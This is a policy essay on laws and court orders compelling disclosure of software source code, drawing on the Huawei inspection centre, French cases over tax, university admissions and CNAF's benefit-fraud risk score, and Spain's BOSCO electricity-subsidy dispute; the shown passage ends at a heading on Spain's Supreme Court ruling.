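# Mandates to disclose algorithms' source code: what they have found and what they suggest for frontier AI

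## What disclosure mandates require and how to tell whether one worked

A disclosure mandate is a law, rule or court order that compels someone to show the code, data or test results behind a piece of software. The disclosure may go to the public, a regulator, or a few reviewers approved by a judge. Over several decades, legislatures, agencies and courts have required such disclosure for voting machines, slot machines, breath testers, benefit calculators, hiring tools and social media platforms. They usually do so because the software determines something important, such as who gets a benefit or whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and the people affected cannot see how. Supporters expect outsiders to find faults that the maker missed or hid, but whether they do depends a good deal on what the owner had to hand over.

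### What there is to disclose

Programmers write source code, which people can more or less read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the ones and zeros that the machine runs. An analyst with the right tools can work out what an executable does, but the analysis is far easier and more complete with the source code, as Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2021) explain in *Seeking the Source*, an article on criminal defendants' right to inspect software.

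A running program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code, including the data it takes in and its configuration, which is the settings an operator can change without touching the code. If its makers used machine learning, its behaviour also depends on learned parameters, which are numbers that a training process computed from examples. The model weights of current AI systems are learned parameters.

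Suppose a statute grants 120 a month to every household with a child and a monthly income of no more than 1,250. The agency's program contains these lines:

```
limit  = setting("income_limit")
income = weekly_pay * 4
if children >= 1 and income <= limit:
    if fraud_score(household) < 0.8:
        pay(120)
    else:
        hold_payment()
```

Someone who reads the lines of code alongside the statute will find two faults. First, the program multiplies weekly pay by 4, but an average month has about 4.33 weeks. A household earning 300 a week has a monthly income of 1,300 and is not entitled to payment, but the program computes 1,200 and pays. Second, the inner condition withholds money from households with a high fraud score, which has no basis in the statute.

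A black-box tester, who can enter cases and see the results but can't read the code, would catch the arithmetic error only by trying a weekly pay between roughly 288 and 312. Tests at 250 or 350 would miss it. Someone who can read the code sees immediately which values to test.

Other faults don't show in the source code. If a clerk forgot to raise the income limit from last year's 1,150, the program will refuse families who qualify. Correct code also produces a wrong decision when a payroll record is wrong. The function `fraud_score` calls a trained model, so the code behind it may show how the agency trained the model, but the rule the model learned is in the parameters. The benefits office may also be running a program compiled from an older version of the code.

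Reviewers can check for that last fault through build matching, which means compiling the code they inspected and comparing the result with the installed program. This can be difficult even for the manufacturer. Bellovin and colleagues cite a 2011 affidavit in which a manager at CMI, a maker of breath testers, swore that the company could not reliably reconstruct one version of its own software.

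### The forms a mandate takes

Mandates differ in who gets to look, and just as much in what those people may say afterwards.

| Form | Who looks | What they may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone who cares to | Anything |
| Inspection by a regulator or testing laboratory | Agency staff, or a private firm that the manufacturer often pays | Usually a verdict or a summary; the details stay confidential |
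| Escrow (deposit with a third party) | Nobody, until a set condition occurs | Whatever the terms of release allow |
| Review under a court's protective order | Lawyers and experts whom the court has approved | They report to the court and the parties; the public learns what the judge unseals |
| Access to data | Researchers or officials who qualify | Usually their findings, without the underlying records |
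| Published outcome audit | An auditor, whom the audited company often hires | The summary figures that the rule prescribes |

Some regulators can inspect source code only as a last resort. Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets market surveillance authorities see a high-risk AI system's source code if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and the authority must have exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover what the authority learns.

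Court review can be just as restrictive. The *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware has the owner load the code onto a password-protected, stand-alone computer held by an independent escrow agent. Two outside lawyers and two experts for the requesting side may use the computer, but they may not print or copy any code unless the owner agrees. The owner's own people may not use the computer again until the exchange of evidence ends.

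Terms like these can determine whether anyone inspects the code. In a Montana drink-driving case that Bellovin and colleagues describe, CMI offered to let the defence expert read its code at its Kentucky headquarters if he destroyed his computer's hard drive before leaving. He refused to sign the agreements because he feared for his licence to practise law. The state's supreme court held that the company had offered reasonable access, though nobody had read the code.

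Some trade agreements limit governments' choice among these forms by restricting them from mandating access to source code. *AI governance and future digital trade policy*, a policy brief, argues that such clauses hinder auditing and regulation, and recommends that negotiators remove them or rewrite them to leave room for regulators. *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (2025) examines the exceptions to these clauses, which are still changing as governments work out how to regulate AI.

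### Is source code worth asking for?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a much-cited paper by seven computer scientists and lawyers, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

They call disclosure "not sufficient" partly because code is hard to read. Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed most internet users, came from a common programming error. It sat for two years in code that anyone was free to read, and the best commercial tools for detecting that class of error missed it too. Code also depends on its environment. The same line can behave differently with another version of a software library, so a reader who has only the code may draw the wrong conclusion. With machine learning, the reader learns which training method the makers used but very little about the resulting rule. A system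 that updates itself after every decision will have changed before anyone can study what its owner disclosed.

Kroll and colleagues also consider a person who wants to know whether the published rule decided her case. In a lottery that assigns everyone a random number and picks the lowest, for example, an operator could rerun the program until a friend wins, even with nothing wrong with the code or the inputs.

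Rice's theorem holds that for any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. This rules out a universal checker, whether it works by reading code or by running it. The theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs, especially those designed to be easy to check.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is "not necessary" because an agency could prove it followed a decision rule without revealing the rule. The agency could publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed digital fingerprint of the rule, before it knows who will apply. Later it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed the sealed rule. Tax inspectors could then answer for their audit selections without teaching tax cheats how to avoid audits. But Kroll and colleagues say designers must build in such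 tools from the start. A regulator examining a voting machine or a breath tester already in use has no commitment to check, so this part of the argument applies mostly to systems that nobody has built yet.

Transparency efforts for government AI have also moved partly away from disclosing source code and data, a shift described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. *Accountable Algorithms* ranks black-box evaluation as the least powerful method available, so it should not be read as an argument for outcome audits instead. It cites a study of online advertising in which researchers changed a user's stated gender and saw the job advertisements change, but could not identify the mechanism. A tester who can also see the code can run all the same tests and choose better cases.

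Bellovin and colleagues argue, however, that some faults are visible only in the code. One of their examples is an encrypted version of Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to remote computers. A bug made it use the same key most of the time, but its output still looked random, as encrypted output should, so ordinary testing would have missed the bug. Other faults occur too rarely for testers to encounter them. A bug that stopped the first launch of the space shuttle Columbia occurred in one of every 67 starts of the shuttle's computers. The fault behind a collapse of AT&T's long-distance network occurred only when certain events happened within a hundredth of a second of each other.

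Testers also tend to check a program against its specification, and the specification may be wrong. The article cites a study of fifty security flaws, twenty-two of which came from errors in the requirements or specifications. A program may also do something that no document mentions. A defence expert who read the code of New York's DNA-matching software found a routine that dropped certain genetic locations from the calculation without any notice to the user.

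Deliberate concealment ought to be the strongest reason to demand code, since a programmer can make hidden behavior stay dormant during tests. Both articles discuss a back door that someone planted in firewalls made by Juniper, a network equipment company. Anyone who knew a secret password, which looked like debugging text, could log in with full privileges. Bellovin and colleagues argue that no conceivable testing would have found the flaw, while Kroll and colleagues use it to show that a back door can survive for years in a security product that experts have reviewed heavily. Both are right, since access to the code made it possible to find the back door but was not enough to expose it for a long time.

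The two groups also ask different questions. *Accountable Algorithms* asks whether code can demonstrate that a system is fair, which means ruling faults out. *Seeking the Source* asks whether hostile outsiders with the code will find faults that the maker and its certifiers missed. Finding such faults is enough to justify most mandates, even if the code cannot show that a system is fair. The groups do not really disagree about machine learning. Bellovin and colleagues quote the sceptics with approval and conclude that defendants need the training data as well as the code.

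### What counts as success

Judging a mandate by its results requires asking whether anyone found a specific fault, whether they found it because of the disclosure, whether the owner then fixed it, and how long the process took. A surfaced problem is a specific fault that became known because of the disclosure and that probably nobody would have found at that time otherwise.

A fault must be specific, so the general verdict that a program is badly written does not count as one here, though it may well be true and worth knowing. An example of a specific fault is code that multiplies by 4 when it should multiply by 4.33.

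It is harder to show that a mandate caused a discovery, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. One of the first published independent reviews of an American electronic voting system found serious weaknesses, but the researchers worked from leaked code, not code disclosed under a mandate. Often a court orders access to code because people already suspect a fault from its effects. The code may then explain the fault, which helps whoever has to repair it or prove a case, but the fault had been discovered before the code was disclosed.

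British inspection of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei shows how the answers can differ. The inspections rest on an agreement between the company and the government, not a statute. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010. Huawei owns it, and a board led by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supervises it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports in 2020.

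In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, which the board attributed to "particularly poor code quality" in the parts that handle users' traffic. Huawei rewrote some of that code and had fixed all the vulnerabilities by the end of 2020. This problem seems to have been fixed fairly quickly once the centre found it. An ageing operating system inside the equipment took longer to deal with. In 2018 the board and the network operators called long-term reliance on it unacceptable. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020. A further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, and a quarter still needed work.

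Matching installed programs to the inspected code came later still. The National Cyber Security Centre wanted inspectors to be able "to routinely show equivalence" between the two, as quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. In 2020, ten years after the inspection centre opened, Huawei met that standard for eight product builds and promised to meet it for all official releases from that December. The HCSEC Oversight Board, however, saw no overall improvement during the year in the quality of Huawei's software engineering. Inspection led to fixes for individual faults but did much less to address whatever was causing them.

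### Clean reports and deterrence

A report that lists no faults may mean that the software is sound or that the inspection was weak. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how often the inspectors would catch a serious fault. Suppose half of all machines of some type have such a fault. If inspectors catch it nine times in ten, a clean report cuts the chance of a fault from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they catch it one time in five, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent. For a prior chance *p* and a detection rate *d*, the chance of a fault after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*), assuming no false alarms.

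Nobody publishes *d*, but there are clues to it: how many days the reviewers had, whether they saw all the code and could compile and run it, who paid them. The best clue is a second look by someone else. Voting machines are the standard warning, because laboratories had certified them before independent teams examined them for California in 2007, and the teams' findings cast doubt on every system. (One of the authors of *Seeking the Source*, Matt Blaze, co-wrote one of those reviews, so he is not a neutral witness, though the underlying reports are public.)

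It also matters what a clean report covers. Ernst & Young audits HCSEC every year, and for 2020 it concluded that the centre's controls had worked. The audit covered HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters. By agreement, it excluded staff competence and the quality of technical testing, which the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed itself. Inspectors can also acknowledge their own limits. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), for example, offered only "limited assurance" that the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment were manageable.

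Deterrence creates the opposite difficulty. A manufacturer that expects strangers to read its code may write it more carefully, or drop a trick it would otherwise have tried. The inspectors then find nothing, and a count of surfaced problems leaves out what may have been the mandate's main effect. Kroll and colleagues describe the same mechanism in random tax audits, where evaders face a risk of detection that they can reduce but never remove. Evidence of deterrence has to come from comparisons, such as between similar products made with and without the prospect of inspection, and these are hard to find.

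Huawei's case offers a little evidence on whether expecting inspection changes how a company writes code. The company knew from 2010 that inspectors in Britain would examine its products, yet nine years later they still found critical flaws caused by poor coding. Expecting inspection had evidently not made its programmers careful enough. It might still have discouraged someone from planting a back door, which is deliberate and would be far more damaging if discovered, but a list of the faults that inspectors found cannot confirm that.

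## France: public bodies' source code under the Digital Republic Act

French law lets anyone ask to see public bodies' source code. Parliament established this right in the Digital Republic Act of October 2016, whereas in Spain it took a Supreme Court ruling. The Act added source code to the statutory list of "administrative documents", which also includes reports, statistics and circulars. Requesters do not have to give a reason or show that the program affected them.

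A person who wants source code first writes to the public body that holds it. If the body refuses or does not answer within a month, the requester can go to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), an independent authority that handles disputes over access to official documents. CADA gives an opinion, which the body is free to ignore. The requester can sue in an administrative court only after going to CADA.

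The Act also created a new exception, which lets a body withhold code if releasing it would endanger the security of the administration's information systems. Older exceptions still apply, including one for documents whose release would hamper the prevention or investigation of offences. An agency could readily invoke that exception for software it uses to choose whom to check for fraud.

A separate duty applies when a public body bases a decision about someone on an algorithm. The body must tell the person so and, if asked, explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and what weights it applied to the case. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. The duty helps people who suspect that a decision against them was wrong. It does little about errors in people's favour, like the one in the previous section's invented benefit program,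 because an overpaid household has no reason to ask for an explanation.

Compliance with the duty to explain is patchy. A report by the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, available on the government site Vie publique, describes persistent problems identified in court rulings and research. These concern the human official's actual role in "partially automated" decisions and the kind of explanation people get. Most of the best-known source code releases followed a complaint to CADA or a lawsuit, and the public bodies often released only part of what outsiders needed.

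### The income tax program

CADA decided in January 2015 that the tax directorate's program for computing income tax was an administrative document, and a Paris court ordered its release in March 2016. The directorate published the code that April, six months before Parliament wrote the principle into the Act.

Outsiders could read the published code but could not run it. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko explained why in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021). The directorate writes its tax rules in M, its own language dating from around 1990, and only the directorate had a compiler for it. Nobody had published an exact definition of M either, so readers had to guess at some of its unusual rules. For example, M distinguishes a box the taxpayer left blank from a box containing zero, and a reader who guesses wrongly how blanks behave in a sum will compute the wrong tax.

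The directorate had also left out the code that runs the whole calculation several times with different inputs. Some tax rules require these repeated runs because they compare what a household owes with a certain advantage to what it would owe without it. M had no way to express the repetition, so the directorate had written that part in C, a general-purpose programming language.

Merigoux and his colleagues reverse-engineered the behaviour of M and wrote a new compiler, Mlang. They also replaced the handwritten C with a small companion language for describing the repeated runs. The directorate let them check their reconstruction against its private test cases, then began moving its own production system to Mlang.

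This was a real but unusual benefit of disclosure. The paper's main result was a working, maintainable toolchain rather than a list of households that had paid the wrong tax, and it required the directorate's help. A citizen could not have recomputed her tax bill from the published files alone, let alone done the build matching described earlier, because she had no compiler. A right to "the source code" is much less useful if it leaves out the compiler, the code that connects the parts, and the tests.

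### University admissions

In 2016 the student campaign group Droits des lycéens asked the education ministry for the source code of Admission Post-Bac (APB), the system that assigned school leavers to university courses. CADA supported the request. In October the ministry sent part of the code on paper, so anyone who wanted to search or test it had to scan or retype it first.

APB's most controversial feature was that it sometimes drew lots. Many French degree courses could not select applicants by their grades. When too many people applied, APB gave priority according to where they lived, how high they had ranked the course and their family situation, then chose at random among those still tied. People knew about the draw before the printout of the code arrived, so it does not count as a surfaced problem in the sense used here. A court in Bordeaux had ruled against it four months earlier,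 in June 2016, in a case about a sports science degree. The code did let outsiders check where in the sequence the draw came. The ministry set out the practice officially in a circular of April 2017, which the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled that December.

In August 2017 the data protection authority also ordered the ministry to stop using software alone to decide who got into these courses. The government replaced APB with a new system, Parcoursup, in 2018.

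The ministry published the core of Parcoursup's code in May 2018, without waiting for a court ruling. The program takes each course's ranked list of applicants, adjusts the order to meet quotas (for students on scholarships, for instance), and sends out offers as places become free. Committees at each university produce the rankings, and many of them use a spreadsheet or their own program to sort thousands of files before anyone reads one. The published code does not cover this step, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a committee counts mathematics grades twice.

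The statute that set up Parcoursup shielded these local methods. Applicants may ask for the criteria and the reasons in their own case, but the general duties to explain and publish algorithms do not apply in the usual way. The student union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its method and won in a Guadeloupe court in February 2019. That June, the Conseil d'État ruled against the union, holding that only applicants could ask, and only about their own files. The Constitutional Council upheld the statute in April 2020 on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish its criteria and disclose how far it used an algorithm to apply them. This condition does not require institutions to publish their code. The local methods, where an unfair rule would most likely be found, therefore stayed closed, although the ministry had opened the part of the process that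 involves the least judgement.

### The family benefits fund's risk score

The most informative French case is the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the national family benefits fund, whose local offices pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Every month a program scores each household, and inspectors get a list of files, highest scores first. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a public note on its current model, the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024. These were less than 1 per cent of all checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons, but 46 per cent of on-site checks by sworn inspectors.

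The score estimates the chance that a file contains an overpayment that totals at least 600 euros and has lasted at least six months, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. Critics often call it a fraud score, but most such overpayments come from mistakes in declarations, and CNAF classed only 7 per cent of the checks that the score triggered as fraud.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, asked for the code. CNAF objected, and CADA gave its opinion in December 2022. In March 2023 CNAF handed over partial copies of old versions, according to the list of exhibits in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief dated 30 January 2026. The association could use these copies to list the variables and weights in CNAF's 2010 and 2014 models.

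It published its findings in November 2023 and accused the fund of discriminating against the poorest claimants. Murielle Lepvraud, a member of parliament, summarised how the scoring worked in a written question to the government, *Algorithme discriminatoire de la CAF*. Each characteristic of a household had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program added these up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published its own analysis a week later.

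By then CNAF had retired both versions. While the public debated them, CNAF was selecting people for checks with a new model, which it had designed in 2018 and put into use in late 2019.

### How coefficients become a score

CNAF's current model, in use since January 2026, works in the same way, and its weights are public. The fund built it using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on 12,000 files that it had picked at random and checked by hand. Of these files, 18 per cent contained a large, long-running overpayment.

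The method works with odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of an overpayment is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Each characteristic has an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1 changes nothing, one above 1 raises the score and one below 1 lowers it. The coefficient in the program is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Adding coefficients is therefore the same as multiplying odds ratios:

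score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + …))

Here *b*₀ is the starting value for a household with none of the listed characteristics, and the other terms are the coefficients that apply to the household.

In a hypothetical couple, the claimant earns a little less than the minimum wage and the partner has no job. They receive between 200 and 1,400 euros a month in benefits, including more than 250 euros of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners. They file quarterly income declarations and have declared no maintenance payments. CNAF's note lists the odds ratios but not the starting value, so this example assumes one that corresponds to a probability of 5 per cent.

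| Characteristic | Odds ratio | Coefficient | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (assumed) | – | −2.94 | 5.0% |
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 0.26 | 6.4% |
| Benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 0.41 | 9.3% |
| *Prime d'activité* above 250 euros | 2.7 | 0.99 | 21.7% |
| Files declarations that ask about maintenance | 1.9 | 0.64 | 34.5% |
| Income of 0.6 to 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 0.10 | 36.7% |

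An odds ratio of 2.7 makes an overpayment less than 2.7 times as likely. In the table, it raises the score from 9.3 to 21.7 per cent, a factor of 2.3. It would raise the score of a household already at 40 per cent to 64 per cent, a factor of only 1.6.

The weights in the table come from the first of two models. CNAF made the second because, since March 2025, income declarations for some benefits have been pre-filled with figures from employers, which should prevent many errors. The second model has no maintenance variable and somewhat different weights. With the same assumed starting value, it would give this couple a score of about 24 per cent. The program averages the two results in proportion to the number of months each model covers. For a file with 14 months before the change and 10 after it, the final score would be (14 × 36.7 + 10 × 24.3)/24, or roughly 32 per cent. The program will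 stop using the first model in March 2027.

Readers can use the weights to check some of the accusations against the fund, but they can also misread the weights. The maintenance variable, for example, seems mostly to pick out people who have to file quarterly declarations, which is where the mistakes occur. The plaintiffs describe it as discrimination by family situation, since maintenance goes to separated parents. But the odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declared some maintenance and for those that declared none, and these two groups make up 55 per cent of CNAF's sample. It is 1 only for people who were never asked.

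### What CNAF's own statistics added

If the claimant in the example were a single parent with the same income and benefits, the odds ratio of 1.3 for a partner without a job would no longer apply and no other would replace it, so the score on the first model would drop from 37 to 31 per cent. Someone with only the code might conclude that the model, if anything, works in single parents' favour.

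CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the fund's ethics committee, reports that single-parent families had 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent of scores under the 2018 model. Their share of the top 5 per cent was 43 per cent under both that model and the first new model, and 40 per cent under the second new model.

Single parents get about half of the very highest scores, but the minutes record that they accounted for 27 per cent of the long and large overpayments. The minutes also record that 31 per cent of single parents' files had a long overpayment, against 18 per cent of all files. Together these figures imply that single parents are about 16 per cent of claimants.

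This can happen even if the coefficients are correct. Single parents more often receive several income-tested benefits at once, and each raises the score a little. A group with a moderately higher average risk makes up a larger share of households nearer the top of the list. Inspectors start there, so a moderate difference in risk becomes a large difference in who gets checked. Readers cannot see this from the coefficients alone, because it depends on how characteristics combine across 13.8 million households.

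The fund's statisticians also looked at other groups in a study of October 2025, which the plaintiffs obtained through the ethics committee and gave to the court. The study compared the top 5 per cent of scores with all claimants in 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net, the top group had a disproportionate share of households whose claimant or partner comes from outside the European Union, single women with children, and families who receive an allowance for a disabled child. Someone inspecting the code would not have found variables for any of these three characteristics, because CNAF had deliberately left nationality and sex out of the new model and its statistical selection had eliminated every variable about disability benefits.

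The code did add some detail to the fund's own description. For example, the plaintiffs noticed that the categories for students and for children without a job apply only to children over 16, which CNAF's note omits. But in this case the public learned more about discrimination from an outcome audit than from the code, although the published weights help to explain where the differences come from.

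### The fund's defence and the lawsuit

CNAF argues that it needs some way to choose which households to check. It has about 700 inspectors who can make on-site checks, and it estimates that 60 per cent of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. The benefits most prone to error depend on income, so a model that finds errors will use information about income. CNAF concedes that the model targets poor households more than well-off ones. But households with no income have little to misreport, and CNAF says they would be checked more often if it selected households at random or checked those that receive the most money.

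The fund also points to how it built the new model. It trained the model on randomly chosen files because training on past inspections would have repeated the inspectors' habits. It chose a method that people can follow, froze the weights for several years, and excluded data on claimants' behaviour, such as how often they log in to their accounts. It kept a sensitive variable only where benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. It has also promised to monitor which groups inspectors check. These include students and the self-employed, whom the fund added because of the public debate over the 2018 model, though the addition cannot be traced to any single release of code. The fund says it introduced the new model because of changes in the benefit rules and a new ethics policy.

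These points are reasonable, but outsiders cannot yet tell how many more errors the model finds in exchange for the extra checks on single parents. The fund has yet to publish the comparison it plans between the model's results and those of a random draw and of a simple rule that picks the households with the highest benefits.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the fund's refusal to abandon the score (case 498440; La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024, and later briefs). Ten more groups have since joined the case, and the Defender of Rights has sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), confirms the discrimination.

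The parties disagree more about the law than about what the program does. French law allows differences in treatment based on a protected characteristic if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means, and CNAF says its score passes this test. It adds that it needs the variables anyway to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs answer that using family situation to work out what someone is owed is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. In their view, giving any protected characteristic an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination.

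They also argue that the score itself is an automated decision of the kind restricted by European data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted such decisions broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores. CNAF replies that inspectors make the decisions. The minutes of its ethics committee contain evidence for both sides. Inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1 per cent, but 37 per cent of files with a score of 0.9 or more go unchecked for a year. Both figures can be true if far more files score 0.9 or more than are in the top 1 per cent.

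On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the four programs that compute the current score. Five days later it filed a brief that, according to the plaintiffs, still defended the secrecy of the code in use and did not mention the publication. By April CNAF (2026) was citing the published code as evidence of its openness. CNAF has evidently accepted, for its current model, any risk that fraudsters could exploit the weights, a common fear among agencies.

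The 2018 model selected households for about six years and was in use when the plaintiffs sued, but CNAF did not publish its code with the new model's. La Quadrature du Net requested the code by registered letter on 28 January 2026 and had no answer when it filed its brief two days later. The association has a technical manual for the 2018 model and CNAF's statistics on the model's results, but not the weights. It expected a hearing in the spring of 2026. As of early December, no ruling in the case appears to have been published.

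## Spain: the seven-year fight over the electricity subsidy program

Spain's 2013 transparency law gives everyone a right to the "contents or documents" that public bodies hold but, unlike the French act, does not mention source code. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, spent seven years fighting a ministry for access to the code of a program called BOSCO. Civio won in September 2025, but it had found faults in the program six years earlier without seeing the code.

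### What BOSCO decides

The *bono social* is a discount on the electricity bills of households that Spanish law classes as vulnerable. The discount was 25 per cent, or 40 per cent for the poorest, according to the competition regulator (CNMC, 2018). AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, an article on the case, put its value at 85 euros a year for someone earning less than 940 euros a month, and 137 euros for someone earning less than half that.

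A household can qualify by income or by status. The income limit depends on how many people live in the home and can rise if, for example, one of them has a disability. Large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement or disability pension qualify by status. The discount is tied to a regulated tariff, which the ministry for ecological transition (MITECO) describes in its *Preguntas frecuentes* (FAQ).

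Households apply to their electricity supplier, which enters their details in BOSCO through the ministry's website. The program checks these details against government records and reports to the supplier that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked. The supplier must follow this result. As Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) explained in the judgment that ended the dispute, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the supplier cannot see the records behind the result, and a refusal comes without reasons.

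### How Civio found the faults

The government tightened the rules in 2017, and everyone who already had the discount had to register again by the end of 2018. According to AlgorithmWatch, about 1.5 million households had been approved by then, out of an estimated 4.5 million that qualified, and more than half a million people had been refused. Nobody has established how many of those refusals were due to errors in BOSCO. The application process also put people off. In a statement quoted by the Spanish magazine La Marea (2018), Eva Belmonte of Civio called it convoluted and hard to understand.

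In mid-2018 Civio and CNMC published an online calculator that told people whether they qualified and helped them apply. Running the same cases through the calculator and BOSCO would have been a good black-box test, but BOSCO accepted cases only from suppliers. Civio does not appear to have published such a comparison. Civio's suspicions about BOSCO came from dozens of calls from people whose applications had failed, according to its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed*.

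AlgorithmWatch gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied on the ground of low income. Her income was over the limit, but she could still qualify as a pensioner. BOSCO rejected her automatically, apparently because it considered only the ground she had applied on. These invented lines show the difference:

```
# what the rules require
eligible = (income <= limit) or minimum_pension or large_family

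# a program that would refuse her
if ground == "income":
    eligible = (income <= limit)
```

The first version accepts her because `minimum_pension` is true, but the second never checks her pension. Since BOSCO gave no reasons, she could not tell from the refusal that applying as a pensioner might have worked.

Civio also told the Supreme Court that BOSCO required consent from large families in cases where the rules did not. Normally, everyone over 14 in the household must consent before the supplier can process an application. Under the ministerial order that the Court quotes, this applies to large families only if they claim the higher discount. A missing signature could therefore block an application from a family that did not need to provide it.

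On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code, and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the authority that handles such disputes, and in February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. It dismissed the ministry's security objections because the ministry had barely argued them, but accepted that copyright protected the code.

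The ministry then handed over two documents. One was a functional analysis, which set out what the program did and how. The other was a list of test cases, which described situations an applicant might be in and how BOSCO would respond to each. Civio says it learned from these documents that the program was turning down eligible people.

The documents confirmed a suspicion that the complaints had raised. The transparency law deserves some credit for this, but the faults barely count as problems it uncovered, because refused applicants had already run into them.

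It is harder to say what the authorities corrected. Civio says it worked with the government in 2018 to fix some of the errors, and later to mitigate the shortcomings it had found in the documents. But neither Civio nor the Supreme Court names a specific correction, and Civio still cited both faults in its final appeal, filed in January 2025. It is unclear whether BOSCO would now accept the widowed pensioner.

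### Comparing the law, the specification and the code

A functional specification is an intermediate document between the law and the code, written in ordinary language so that someone who knows the benefit rules can check it without being able to program. Checking the whole system takes three comparisons, and Civio had the documents for only one.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What an outsider needs |
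|---|---|---|
| Law with specification | A rule that the designers omitted or misread | The specification |
| Specification with source code | A programmer's departure from the design | The source code as well |
| Source code with installed program | An old or altered version in use | Build matching |

The first comparison takes little effort and is often worthwhile because, as Bellovin and colleagues pointed out, specifications are a common source of faults. For example, the designers may have overlooked some pensioners.

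Suppose BOSCO's specification correctly raises the income limit when anyone in the household has a disability, but the code checks only the applicant. The program would wrongly refuse some parents of disabled children. Neither the specification nor a list of the designers' expected responses would reveal the mistake, and actual test results would reveal it only if someone had tested a household where the disabled person was not the applicant. A reader comparing the specification with the code could spot it without waiting for a parent to complain. They could also spot errors in applicants' favour, which, as in France, go unreported.

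In December 2021, the first court to hear the case, a central administrative court in Madrid, held that the two documents showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly, and that Civio's claim of errors therefore had no basis. The court was right that outsiders can learn a lot from such documents, as Civio had, but a design document cannot show that the programmers followed the design.

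The court also saw no harm in cases where BOSCO could not reach a result, because applicants could then send in their documents. But under the ministerial order, as the Tribunal Supremo later quoted it, suppliers must reject those applications and pass on the program's reason.

### The state's case for secrecy

Civio appealed and lost again in April 2024, at the Audiencia Nacional, a national court. The government's lawyers had argued throughout that BOSCO was only a tool. They said the law set the conditions for the discount, and a household that disagreed with a refusal could prove that it met them, whether or not the program had malfunctioned. This gives a remedy to people who know the rules and are willing to contest a refusal, but it does little to find a fault that affects thousands of households in the same way.

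The state also claimed copyright in the program and warned that others could copy it. Civio replied that BOSCO was something like an official act, which Spanish law excludes from copyright, because the program translated the law into a formula and applied it to people.

The security argument relied on two expert reports. One, by the head of the unit that ran BOSCO, focused on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker discovers before the defenders know about them. He argued that having the source code would make such a flaw easier to find. The ministry's antivirus software and security patches would not cover it, because their makers would not know about it either, and the attacker could work undetected for some time. The attacker might read or alter records of people's incomes, disabilities or history as victims of gender violence, move on to other databases, use the ministry's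 computers to mine cryptocurrency, or impersonate the ministry in a fraud.

The other report came from the National Cryptologic Centre, the part of Spain's intelligence service that protects government systems. The centre concluded that revealing source code objectively makes vulnerabilities in any application more severe, and that the danger is greater when the application handles sensitive information.

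The security concern has some merit, since source code helps attackers as well as auditors. But the passages the courts relied on identify no weakness in BOSCO itself and would apply equally to almost any government program connected to personal records.

### The Supreme Court's answers

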